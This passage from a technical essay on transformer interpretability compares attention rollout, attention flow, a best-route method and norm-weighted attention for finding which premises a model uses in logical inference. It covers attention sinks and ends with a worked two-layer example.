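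They compared these effects with rollout, flow and their own method, RIFT, which scores a token by its best single route. A link's resistance is one divided by its strength, a route's resistance is the sum of its links' resistances, and the token's score is one divided by the lowest route resistance. A link with a strength of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum, so one weak link gives the whole route a low score. They chose this method after exploratory tests, then fixed the code and the criteria for success before computing any effects for 576 new prompts. The table gives the average rank correlations with the measured effects. The third column shows the agreement between the two replacements, which indicates how noisy the effects are, and the last column shows the result of scoring tokens only by how close they are to the answer position.

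| Prompts | Number | Two replacements | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First-value recall | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest. The order was less strict in Llama, where the correlation between flow and closeness to the answer position ranged from −0.67 to −0.55. Rollout also favoured early tokens, with correlations from −0.91 to −0.54 across the datasets. This tendency develops with depth. When Jin and colleagues used only the first two layers of the 1.7B models, rollout favoured tokens near the answer position (0.59), but with all 28 layers it favoured early ones (−0.66).

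Rollout and flow did worst on the two-hop prompts, which are the most relevant to proof trees because the answer depends on two records. But the layout explains much of this. Jin and colleagues put the prose in a block before the records, so the relevant records were close to the question, and any method that favours early tokens was bound to do badly. Flow scored −0.50, exactly the negative of the 0.50 for closeness to the question. If the records had come first, flow would probably have done well, again because of position. There were also only 34 two-hop prompts, all from two Qwen3 models, because Llama didn't pass the initial screening for this task.

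The case against flow therefore rests on its fixed order, not on the size of any one correlation. Rollout contains some information about relevance, but too little for choosing premises. Its correlations were 0.23 on single-hop prompts, where prose separated the records, and 0.32 on Wikipedia questions. On the synthetic prompts, Jin and colleagues also estimated how often a token from a relevant record would score higher than a token from elsewhere. The estimates were 95% to 99% for RIFT, 58% to 73% for rollout and 43% to 61% for flow, where guessing would give 50%.

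### What the best route establishes

RIFT's results are encouraging for the use of attention weights as evidence, because RIFT uses the same weights as rollout and flow. It predicted the effect of replacing a token 77% to 96% as well as the effect of a different replacement for that token did. It outperformed rollout, flow and closeness on all nine datasets.

RIFT's best route from the token that contained the answer was a single jump to the answer position in 94% to 100% of prompts, which doesn't show that RIFT can trace an inference step by step. In the Qwen3 models, this jump usually happened at one particular layer, such as layer 20 of 28, although Jin and colleagues didn't intervene on that layer to confirm its role. A much simpler measure, the largest attention weight that the answer position gives a token in any layer, scored only 0.03 to 0.20 below RIFT. These results make sense for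 lookup tasks, where the model only needs to copy a letter from the prompt. "Anne is calm", however, has to be inferred from two premises, and Jin and colleagues don't report whether the best route from the first record in a two-hop chain passes through the second.

It is less certain why adding up the routes works so poorly. Rollout is the sum over all routes, which would measure influence correctly if the attention weights stayed fixed and every head passed on vectors unchanged. Jin and colleagues suggest that the relevant content travels through a few strong routes, while the enormous number of weak ones adds up to an effect of position. This is plausible because the vectors that real routes deliver can cancel out, whereas rollout's terms are all positive and cannot.

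Besides having few two-hop prompts, the study is limited to models with at most 4 billion parameters, prompts with at most 307 tokens, and single-token answers. The 12 tokens also include more relevant ones than a random sample would. Rollout did better when Jin and colleagues measured how sensitive the model was to tiny changes in a token's vector, matching or beating RIFT in two of the seven synthetic datasets. Replacing a token tests premise use more directly, though, because a tiny change in a vector doesn't correspond to any different premise.

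Their timings also remove much of the reason for using flow, because it took longer than the token-replacement experiments that attention was supposed to save researchers from running. Scoring every token of a Wikipedia prompt on a CPU took about 0.1 milliseconds with rollout, 1.3 milliseconds with RIFT and about 73 seconds with flow. Replacing every token once on a GPU took 4.4 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds with Llama.

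### Correcting for position

Jin and colleagues tested only the standard versions of rollout and flow, so a defender can reply that a corrected version might do better. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, had already proposed a correction for flow in decoders. They require that if all links have the same capacity *c*, every token should get the score *c*, wherever it stands. To achieve this for a source token *m* and a predicted token *n*, with *O* tokens in total, they divide the flow by

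$$1 + (O - (n - m)) - m = 1 + O - n$$

The source position *m* cancels out, so the formula as printed divides every token's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Jin and colleagues' result for equal links implies that the right divisor is the number of positions from the source to the answer position, counting both. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, this correction would only replace flow's first-to-last ranking of tokens with a roughly last-to-first one. The answer position's last-layer link to itself is at least 0.5, so all the flow scores lie between 0.5 and 1, while the divisors run from 1 to more than 100. A token more than twice as far from the end as another would therefore always rank below it.

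Metzger and colleagues support their method with examples rather than systematic tests. In one example relevant to premises, they trained an encoder-decoder transformer to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula, and gave it "b or (a and not a)". The part in brackets can never be true, so only *b* matters, and the flow from *a* was much smaller than the flow from *b*, even when they swapped the two parts. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single formula in two orders, and an encoder has no causal mask.

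In the decoders GPT-2 and DialoGPT, they found that the first token contributed most to the flow regardless of the text. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from Reddit, where many comments are very short. The number of routes from the first token is a simpler explanation, since it applies to both models and doesn't depend on what they learned.

### Adding gradients to flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht address a different weakness of flow. Suppose two facts can reach the answer position only through the same link, which has a capacity of 0.4. If we compute one flow for all tokens together, the maximum is 0.4, but nothing determines how to divide it. Assigning 0.3 to one fact and 0.1 to the other is as valid as the reverse, so the ranking of the premises depends on which solution the algorithm finds. Abnar and Zuidema avoid this ambiguity by computing a separate maximum for each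 token, but then both facts can get the full 0.4.

Generalized attention flow adds a term to the optimisation that penalises links for being close to empty or full, which leaves exactly one solution. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a standard game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. They also show that a similar earlier claim about ordinary attention flow fails because the flow isn't unique. The payoff being divided is the flow through the attention graph, not the model's answer, so the scores can still credit a premise that the model didn't use.

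Their most successful version also changes the capacities by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient and setting negative products to zero. On four of the five classification datasets, masking the tokens that this version ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted label more than masking those ranked highest by any competing method. The average drop was 0.03 to 0.19 larger than with attention weights alone. This comparison suggests that much of the success comes from the gradients, which require a backward pass through the model for a particular output. The tests cover only encoders, so they provide no evidence that gradients would remove the bias towards early tokens in a decoder.

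### Matching the average profile

Rollout has a better defence in a recent theory of position bias. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace the fixed factor of one half with a share $\lambda_l$ that they measure in each layer:

$$R_l = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l\,W_l$$

They prove that, under certain assumptions, the first token eventually has all the influence if the sum of these shares grows without limit as layers are added. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some influence. With a fixed share of one half, the sum grows without limit, so the result agrees with the three-token example.

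To test the theory, they measured how much each position influences the next token in ten decoders, averaged over many texts from three collections. Influence was typically highest at the beginning and end of the text and lower in the middle. They then measured how far this profile was from the one rollout predicts. Their measure was the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. This distance averaged 0.60 with the fixed share of one half and 0.09 with the measured shares. The distances were similar, at 0.63 and 0.10, when they measured influence by blanking out tokens instead of using gradients.

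This is strong evidence that the factor of one half is wrong and that it causes much of the excessive weight on early tokens. But it isn't evidence that rollout finds the right premises. For the five models that use ALiBi, a method that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed from the attention scores everything that depended on the text. The resulting rollout would be the same whether a prompt was about Anne or Bob, and it still matched the average profile well. For the other five models, which include Qwen3, they also took the value vectors into account, so the match there doesn't show what attention weights can do by themselves. They state that they aim to explain systematic position bias, not to attribute the output for a particular input.

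An accurate average profile can be a poor guide to a single question. In Jin and colleagues' prompts, the effect of replacing a token was nearly unrelated to its position, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.12 across the datasets, because the relevant record could be almost anywhere. If the only relevant premise is in the middle of a prompt, a score that reproduces the usual profile will rank it below irrelevant statements at either end. Rollout with measured shares might still do better than standard rollout when it uses the prompt's own attention weights, but Jin and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

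## Attention sinks and the size of value vectors

Rollout, flow and RIFT treat an attention weight as the amount of information moving from one position to another. In most trained decoders, however, much of the weight goes to attention sinks, which supply very little information. Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in 2023 while looking for an efficient way to run language models on long streams of text, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

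Attention sinks arise partly because softmax makes a head distribute a total weight of one at every position, even where no token is relevant to what the head does. Suppose a position can attend to 20 tokens and all of them score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.05, and the head adds an average of 20 unrelated vectors to the residual stream. If the first token always scores 5 instead, it gets 0.89 and the others get 0.006 each. A relevant token with a score of 8 would still get 0.95 and leave the first token with 0.05. The first token therefore gets most of the weight only when no other token is relevant, and the head then adds little to the residual stream if that token's value vector is short.

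### A short value and a favourable angle

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention, averaged over the positions of a 64-token text. By this measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL had a sink, 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Sinks depend little on the meaning of the text, since 91% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B still had one when the text was random tokens.

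In LLaMA3-8B, the running vector at the first position becomes far longer than those at other positions within the first few layers, because a few of its coordinates grow enormously. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard size, which preserves the enormous coordinates and shrinks the rest. The resulting key and value are both much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key should make for a low score, since

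$$q_i \cdot k_1 = \|q_i\|\,\|k_1\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the query and the key. But Gu and colleagues found that the angle more than makes up for the length. The first token's key points so nearly in the direction of the other tokens' queries that it gets the highest scores anyway.

To test whether a sink has to contribute anything to a head's output, Gu and colleagues trained small models in which every head had one extra learned key, with a value fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% of heads had a sink at the extra key. The models predicted text as well as those without the extra key. Because its value was zero, these heads gave much of their attention to a key that could affect their output only by taking weight away from other tokens. When the researchers fixed the extra value at a long vector, the sink went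 back to the first token.

Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which weights each token independently, so the weights don't have to sum to a fixed total. In models with a billion parameters, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, with slightly worse predictions. In a smaller model, forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to one brought the sinks back. This is good evidence that the fixed total is a cause of sinks, but it doesn't explain why the first token becomes the sink. That seems to depend on the training data. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every training text, the sink moved to that token.

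### What sinks are for

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes that sinks are a protective mechanism that models learn in training to keep information from different tokens from mixing too much. When a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a first token whose value vector is close to zero, it barely changes the residual stream, so each position keeps its own content. If this is right, rollout is wrong to count the 0.9 as information arriving from the first token, because the effect of that weight is that the head moves hardly any information.

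The first position's enormous vector seems less important to attention sinks than it looks. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without layer normalisation, the step that rescales the vectors. The first position's vector was no longer exceptionally long, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

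In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) identified the parts that produce the sink in the smallest GPT-2. Each head adds a learned vector *b*, the query bias, to every query, so the score for attending to position $j$ always includes the term $b \cdot k_j$, where $k_j$ is the key at that position. GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position vector into one with a few very large coordinates, and the key matrices of later heads turn this into keys that point in the direction of *b*.

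In their 40-token texts, tokens in the second half gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average. Removing the query bias reduced this to 25.1%, and giving the first position the second position's place vector reduced it to 1.7%. Erasing the first token's word vector left it at 56.1%. So in GPT-2, the first token becomes the sink whatever word it is. This may explain part of the result of Hou and colleagues' pruning test, since some of the position-tracking heads that GPT-2 could do without may only have been attending to a sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many other models have sinks but no query bias, so the circuit isn't universal.

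Some newer models have a gate that makes sinks unnecessary. In its simplest form, the gate multiplies the head's output by a number $g_i$ that the model computes from its input:

$$o_i = g_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

When $g_i$ is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its weights go. This is good for the model, but it doesn't make raw attention a better guide to which premises the model uses. An idle head is easy to recognise when its weight goes to a sink. A gated head could instead give "Bob is tall" a weight of 0.9 while its gate was closed, and its attention map would look the same as one from a head that was using the sentence.

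Sinks do affect what a model predicts. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) found that the more they shortened the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the worse the model predicted text. These vectors point slightly away from other tokens' values, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' values have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Cunningham and Cirone suggest that the sink cancels the drift that would otherwise build up from many small, irrelevant weights. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that, in two models that process sound and video, setting the dominant coordinate of the sinks' keys to zero reduced both the attention the sinks received and the models' accuracy.

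Neither result implies that a sink at the first token holds a premise. The causal mask allows the first position to attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever premises follow. The weight on it varies, because a relevant premise takes weight away from the sink. Later layers could in principle respond to that change, but the content of the premise has to come from other positions.

### Effects on a proof tree

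Some models' software puts a special start token before the prompt, and this token becomes the sink. Without one, the sink in Anne's prompt is likely to be "Anne", the first word of the first premise. For example, the question mark might give a weight of 0.80 to "Anne", 0.04 to the other words of "Anne is kind", 0.09 to the rule, 0.02 to "Bob is tall" and 0.05 to the question. The fact would then have a total of 0.84 and seem about nine times as important as the rule. If we moved Bob's sentence to the front and the pattern stayed the same, "Bob is tall" would have 0.82 and look like the main premise. A comparison with the gold proof would reveal the error only in the second case, because "Anne is kind" does belong in the proof.

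A start token prevents this, but it leaves a total weight of only 0.15 for the three statements. A researcher might try to correct for this by deleting the start token's weight and dividing the other weights by their sum. This doesn't change their ranking within a single head, because it multiplies them all by the same number, but it can make an average over heads much worse. The table shows an invented layer with one head that reads the rule and three idle heads.

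| | Start token | "Anne is kind" | Rule | "Bob is tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reads the rule | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Each of the three idle heads | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Average of the four heads | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Average, if we delete the start token in each head first | – | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The distractor ranks first in the last row because rescaling multiplies the idle heads' weights by 33 and the working head's weights by only 1.25. Tiny, probably meaningless differences in the idle heads' weights then determine the ranking. Averaging before deleting the start token avoids this and keeps the rule ranked first.

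Deleting a sink while the model is running, by contrast, makes the model compute new weights. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports such an experiment on models that take both images and text, where parts of the image can become sinks. When an image sink was removed in models with full attention, the attention moved to the sink in the text rather than to the part of the image that the question was about, and the answers stayed nearly the same. Anyone who relied on the attention map would therefore have described two different processes behind nearly identical answers.

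### Full stops

Sinks can also form later in the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists delimiters and words with little meaning as sinks, along with the initial tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that early layers prepare these sinks. Replacing such a token's internal vectors in those layers with an average token's often prevented the sink from forming.

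A sink in the middle of the prompt is more troublesome for a proof tree than one at the start, because it can hold information about a premise. The full stop after "Anne is kind" follows the whole sentence, so its position can store information from all of it. If a head's attention weight from the question mark to this full stop is 0.3, the head may be idle, or it may be retrieving the fact from where an earlier layer stored it, as Hong and colleagues assumed of the full stops after rules. Researchers disagree similarly about sinks in general. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, one study describes them as null positions and another as places where a model stores information for later use.

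The weight alone can't show which of these is true of a particular full stop. The length of its transformed value $f(x_j)$ in that head helps, because a vector close to zero can add very little to the head's output. A long vector is harder to interpret, since it might be the same after every sentence. A researcher could check this by changing the premise to "Anne is rude" and seeing whether $f(x_j)$ changes, as it should if the full stop stores the fact, or stays almost the same, as it should if the full stop is idle. Activation patching could then show whether the answer depends on the stored content.

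### Stripes in a map of Qwen3-8B

A published attention map shows why this is a practical problem. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* plots three heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B while the model reasons step by step about whether Gary is red. In head 8, many later tokens attend to the word "round" in the intermediate conclusion "Gary is round", forming a vertical stripe. The paper calls this an aggregation head and takes the stripe to mean that the conclusion contributes to the steps that follow.

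A sink also makes a vertical stripe. "Round" is an informative word that the later steps need, so the paper's interpretation is plausible and this probably isn't an ordinary sink. But the map shows only weights, which would look the same if the value vectors at "round" were tiny. The map also covers the generated reasoning and not the beginning of the prompt, where we would expect the main sink, so we can't tell whether the stripe accounts for most of the head's attention or a small remainder.

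The paper also observes that logical symbols in the generated text get much less attention than words such as "Gary". This doesn't show that the symbols contribute little, because a token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) reports that many tokens in GPT-2 have very small weights and very long value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice what a value vector of length 1 would contribute if it had all of the head's attention. Selecting premises by raw attention can therefore include some that contribute nothing and leave out others that contribute a lot.

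### Multiplying the weight by the length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the simplest correction in 2020. A head's output is the sum of the terms $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$. If we remove the term for position *j* and hold the other weights fixed, the output moves by exactly that term, and the distance it moves is

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

because α is never negative. This product is norm-weighted attention. In Anne's prompt, a sink with a weight of 0.80 and a transformed value of length 0.05 would score 0.04. A word in the rule with a weight of 0.09 and a length of 2 would score 0.18. For a layer with several heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors that the heads take from position *j* and then measure the length of the sum:

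$$\Big\|\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, f^{h}(x_j)\Big\|$$

This is better than averaging the heads' scores because two heads may take opposite vectors from the same token, which cancel when added.

They tested the measure on BERT with 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The lengths $\|f(x_j)\|$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head where they varied most. BERT's input format puts a marker called the separator after each paragraph, and researchers had been puzzled by how much attention it received. Clark and colleagues had suggested that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply to the input, and had found that changing its weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Norm-weighted attention supports this explanation, because the separator's contribution was small. The rank correlation between the separator's weight and the length of its transformed value was −0.69, so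 heads that gave it more attention tended to take a shorter vector from it.

The correlation was only −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for ordinary words. A large weight on punctuation is therefore less reliably offset by a short vector than a large weight on the separator is, which is another reason to examine full stops individually. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they got about as much attention. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75. This might matter for logical problems, where very common words such as "if" and "not" can decide the answer, but the correlation covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show how BERT treats those words.

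Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word with a German one. They measured the alignment error rate, which is 0 when the matches agree completely with human annotations. The rate depends on whether one matches the English word the model has just read or the one it is about to write. When the model has read "a" and is about to write "student", its early layers attend mainly to "ein", the counterpart of "a", and its later layers to "Schüler", the counterpart of "student". In the best layer, using norm-weighted instead of raw attention lowered the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 for the word just read and from 47.7 to 41.4 for the next word. An older statistical alignment program, fast_align, scored 28.4.

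These improvements are real but modest, and the researchers needed the correct matches to choose the layers that produced them. Choosing the layer with the largest norms gave the best result for the word just read, but for the next word it gave an error rate of 83.0, about twice that of the best layer. Someone without a gold proof therefore couldn't rely on norms to find the right layer. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels also applies to these word matches.

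One could avoid the correction by building models that scale all value vectors to the same length, although the matrix $W_O$ can still change the lengths afterwards. Bricken and Pehlevan trained a version of GPT-2 with this scaling, and it did practically as well in training as the ordinary version.

### How much attention adds to the residual stream

Norm-weighted attention compares the tokens that a position attends to, but it leaves out the vector that is already there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, included it, together with the layer normalisation that follows attention in BERT. Normalisation looks like an obstacle to splitting a vector into parts, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector. But every part has the same divisor. If *y* is the sum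 of the parts $y_j$ that come from the various positions, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where *m* is the mean of a vector's coordinates, *s*(*y*) is the standard deviation of the whole sum, γ and β are learned constants, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The split is exact.

They then grouped the parts. Let $c_i$ be the sum of everything that position *i* takes from other positions, and $p_i$ everything that comes from its own vector, whether through the residual connection or through attention to itself. The mixing ratio is

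$$r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|p_i\|}$$

The table gives the average ratio per layer on the Wikipedia text, according to how much of the layer the calculation includes.

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norm-weighted attention | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's factor of one half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
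| Norm-weighted attention and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's assumption thus overstates the mixing in these models by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the error compounds over the layers. If we treat the ratios as shares and count only what stays in place, a position would retain 0.03% of its original vector after 12 layers with a ratio of 48.6%, and about 8% with a ratio of 18.8%. Choosing a different fixed ratio wouldn't fix this, because the ratio in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% depending on the token and the layer. It also varied with model size, averaging 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest. These models are encoders, but Herasimchyk and colleagues' results with measured shares suggest the same for decoders.

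These ratios seem to conflict with the much stronger mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT. Much of the difference probably arises because Brunner and colleagues added the separate influences of all the other tokens, while the mixing ratio sums those tokens' vectors before taking the length, so opposing vectors cancel. Brunner and colleagues' measure also covers the feed-forward network, which Kobayashi and colleagues left out.

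Attention can be important for the answer even when the mixing ratio is low. All information about Anne at the question mark has to arrive through attention, even if attention's contribution never makes up more than a fifth of the vector's length.

### Direction and cancellation

Later methods extend this decomposition. ALTI scores each term by how close it is to the layer's output vector rather than by its length, then multiplies the layers' scores together as rollout does. GlobEnc still uses length, but also includes each layer's second normalisation, which comes after the feed-forward network. DecompX keeps a separate vector for every input token through all the layers, approximating the feed-forward networks, so it can estimate what each token contributes to a particular output. The information flow routes method works backwards from the prediction and keeps only the links whose scores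 exceed a threshold.

Length alone can mislead because vectors also have directions. Cunningham and Cirone therefore define a token's contribution as the part of its term that points the same way as the output, relative to the output's length:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \cdot o_i}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the token's vector and the output. The contributions sum to one, and a token that works against the output has a negative one. In Llama-3.1-8B, weights by themselves accounted for 45% of the variation in this quantity among tokens after the first. Weights multiplied by lengths accounted for 58%, and weights multiplied by cosines for 83%. For the first token, weights accounted for only 8%. Since the contribution is by definition the product of all three factors, these figures show only that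 direction varies a lot, and not that the measure is right.

Their removal tests are better evidence. They ranked tokens by each measure in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Contributions identified the important and the unimportant tokens best in every model, followed by the measures that include length, and raw attention did worst. The tests left the sinks in place because removing them does so much damage that raw attention and norm-weighted attention would have been at a disadvantage. Each score is an average over all later positions, so the tests measure which tokens matter to a text in general, not which premise a particular answer used.

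Contributions may not be a better measure of premise use than lengths. Suppose a head takes the vector (2, 0) from "Anne is kind", (−2, 0) from "Bob is tall" and (0, 1) from the rule. The first two cancel, so the output is (0, 1). The contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only the rule seems to matter. But if we removed Bob's vector and left the other weights alone, the output would become (2, 1). The lengths, 2, 2 and 1, correctly predict how far the output would move if we removed each vector. Contributions don't measure this change because they only describe what the existing sum consists of, and premise use is about what would happen without one of its terms.

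Neither measure covers what later layers do with the result. A head in a later layer can write the opposite vector and erase what an earlier head wrote, which no measure of a single layer can detect. Even a vector that survives may make no difference. Let *u* be the direction in the final residual stream that raises the score of "yes" relative to "no". Leaving out the final normalisation, a head's direct effect on that choice through token *j* is

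$$\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \cdot u$$

A vector of length 1 along *u* has more direct effect than a vector of length 10 at right angles to *u*, which has none. The long vector could still affect the answer indirectly if a later layer reads it, but we can't tell from its length whether one does. This may partly explain why Jin and colleagues found that including value norms barely changed RIFT's accuracy.

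When researchers split up the output, they usually treat the final normalisation's divisor *s*(*y*) as a constant, although removing a head's output would change it. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. They calculated each attention head's effect on the correct token's score using a constant divisor, then compared it with the effect of subtracting the head's output and normalising again. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. In the version of the model without layer normalisation, they were identical. An arithmetically exact split of a normalised vector can therefore still be a poor predictor of the effect of removing one part.

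## One inference scored in four ways

Raw attention, norm-weighted attention, rollout and flow can give conflicting results even for an inference small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a transformer with two layers and one head per layer answers the question about Anne, and each sentence occupies one position. S is the start token, F is the fact "Anne is kind", R is the rule, D is the distractor "Bob is tall", and Q is the question, which is also the answer position. Each row of weights shows how one position divides its attention.

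| | S | F | R | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, weights from S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, weights from F | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, weights from R | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, weights from D | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, weights from Q | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, weights from Q | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Layer 2, length of the transformed value | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 1 |

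We also stipulate what the model does with the premises. In layer 1, the rule's position takes in the fact, and the feed-forward network there checks whether the fact meets the rule's condition. The rule's transformed value in layer 2 is a vector of length 3. It points in the direction *u*, which favours "yes" over "no", if the condition is met, and in the opposite direction if it isn't. Everything else that reaches the question is at right angles to *u*, and changing a word doesn't change the attention weights.

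The preference for "yes" is then 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, which gives "yes" a probability of 61% if "yes" and "no" are the only options. Changing "kind" to "rude" in either the fact or the rule's condition turns 0.45 into −0.45, and the model answers "no". Changing "tall" to "short" has no effect. The model therefore uses F and R but not D, which matches the gold proof.

### The arithmetic

The raw scores are the layer 2 weights, which are 0.25 for D, 0.15 for R and 0.05 for F. Norm weighting multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it scales, which gives 0.45 for R (0.15 × 3), 0.10 for D (0.25 × 0.4) and 0.05 for F (0.05 × 1).

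Rollout and flow both start from links that are half the attention weights, with an extra 0.5 from each position to itself for the residual stream. In layer 2, the question's links to F, R, D and itself are 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and 0.525. Rollout multiplies the links along each route and adds up the products. In the sums below, the terms stand for routes that pass through F, R, D and Q after layer 1, in that order, leaving out positions that the causal mask rules out:

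$$\begin{aligned}
F &: 0.025(0.6) + 0.075(0.3) + 0.125(0.05) + 0.525(0.05) = 0.070\\
R &: 0.075(0.55) + 0.125(0.05) + 0.525(0.05) = 0.074\\
D &: 0.125(0.55) + 0.525(0.05) = 0.095
\end{aligned}$$

Flow treats the same links as capacities, so each route carries only as much as its weaker link. With just two layers, no two routes from the same token share a link, and the maximum flow is simply the sum:

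$$\begin{aligned}
F &: 0.025 + 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.200\\
R &: 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.175\\
D &: 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175
\end{aligned}$$

RIFT, which scores only the best single route, as one divided by its total resistance, makes a useful fifth comparison:

$$\begin{aligned}
F &: 1/(1/0.3 + 1/0.075) = 0.060\\
R &: 1/(1/0.55 + 1/0.075) = 0.066\\
D &: 1/(1/0.55 + 1/0.125) = 0.102
\end{aligned}$$

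The table collects the results. Only the order within a row matters, since the methods use different scales.

| Score | F (used) | R (used) | D (not used) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | D, R, F |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | R, D, F |
| Rollout | 0.070 | 0.074 | 0.095 | D, R, F |
| Flow | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.175 | F, then R and D tied |
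| Best single route | 0.060 | 0.066 | 0.102 | D, R, F |

No score ranks both premises the model uses above the distractor. The start token scores higher than all three statements in raw attention (0.50), rollout (0.473) and flow (0.775), although the vector it contributes in layer 2 has a length of only 0.05. Using layer 1 for the raw scores wouldn't help, because the attention weights from the question to F, R and D are equal there.

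### What goes wrong in each score

Norm weighting correctly ranks the rule (R) first, but it covers only one layer. Information from the fact (F) reaches the answer through the rule's vector, so its influence counts towards R's score of 0.45. F's score includes only what passes directly from F's position to the question.

Rollout includes the route from the fact through the rule, but this route contributes only 0.0225 of F's score of 0.070. The direct route, which carries the fact to the question in layer 1 and keeps it there, contributes slightly more (0.0263), although the model does not use that route.

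Flow is the only method that ranks the fact first, and it does so only because the fact comes earlier in the prompt. That position gives F one more route, which adds 0.025 to the same three terms that make up R's sum. Flow is also insensitive to the link on which the inference depends. If the rule's attention weight on the fact were 0.15 instead of 0.6, with the difference going to the start token, F's score would still be 0.200, because the link from the rule to the question can't carry more than 0.075.

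The best route from the fact goes through the rule, so RIFT finds the right chain even though it scores the fact below the distractor. That result depends on how RIFT scores a route. Jin and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies the links, and in this example its best route from the fact is the direct one, since 0.05 × 0.525 is larger than 0.3 × 0.075. A proof tree based on that route would leave out the step from the fact to the rule. Another of their variants scores a route only by its weakest link, which gives D 0.125 and both F and R 0.075. All three versions put the distractor first.

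### Two repairs that work here

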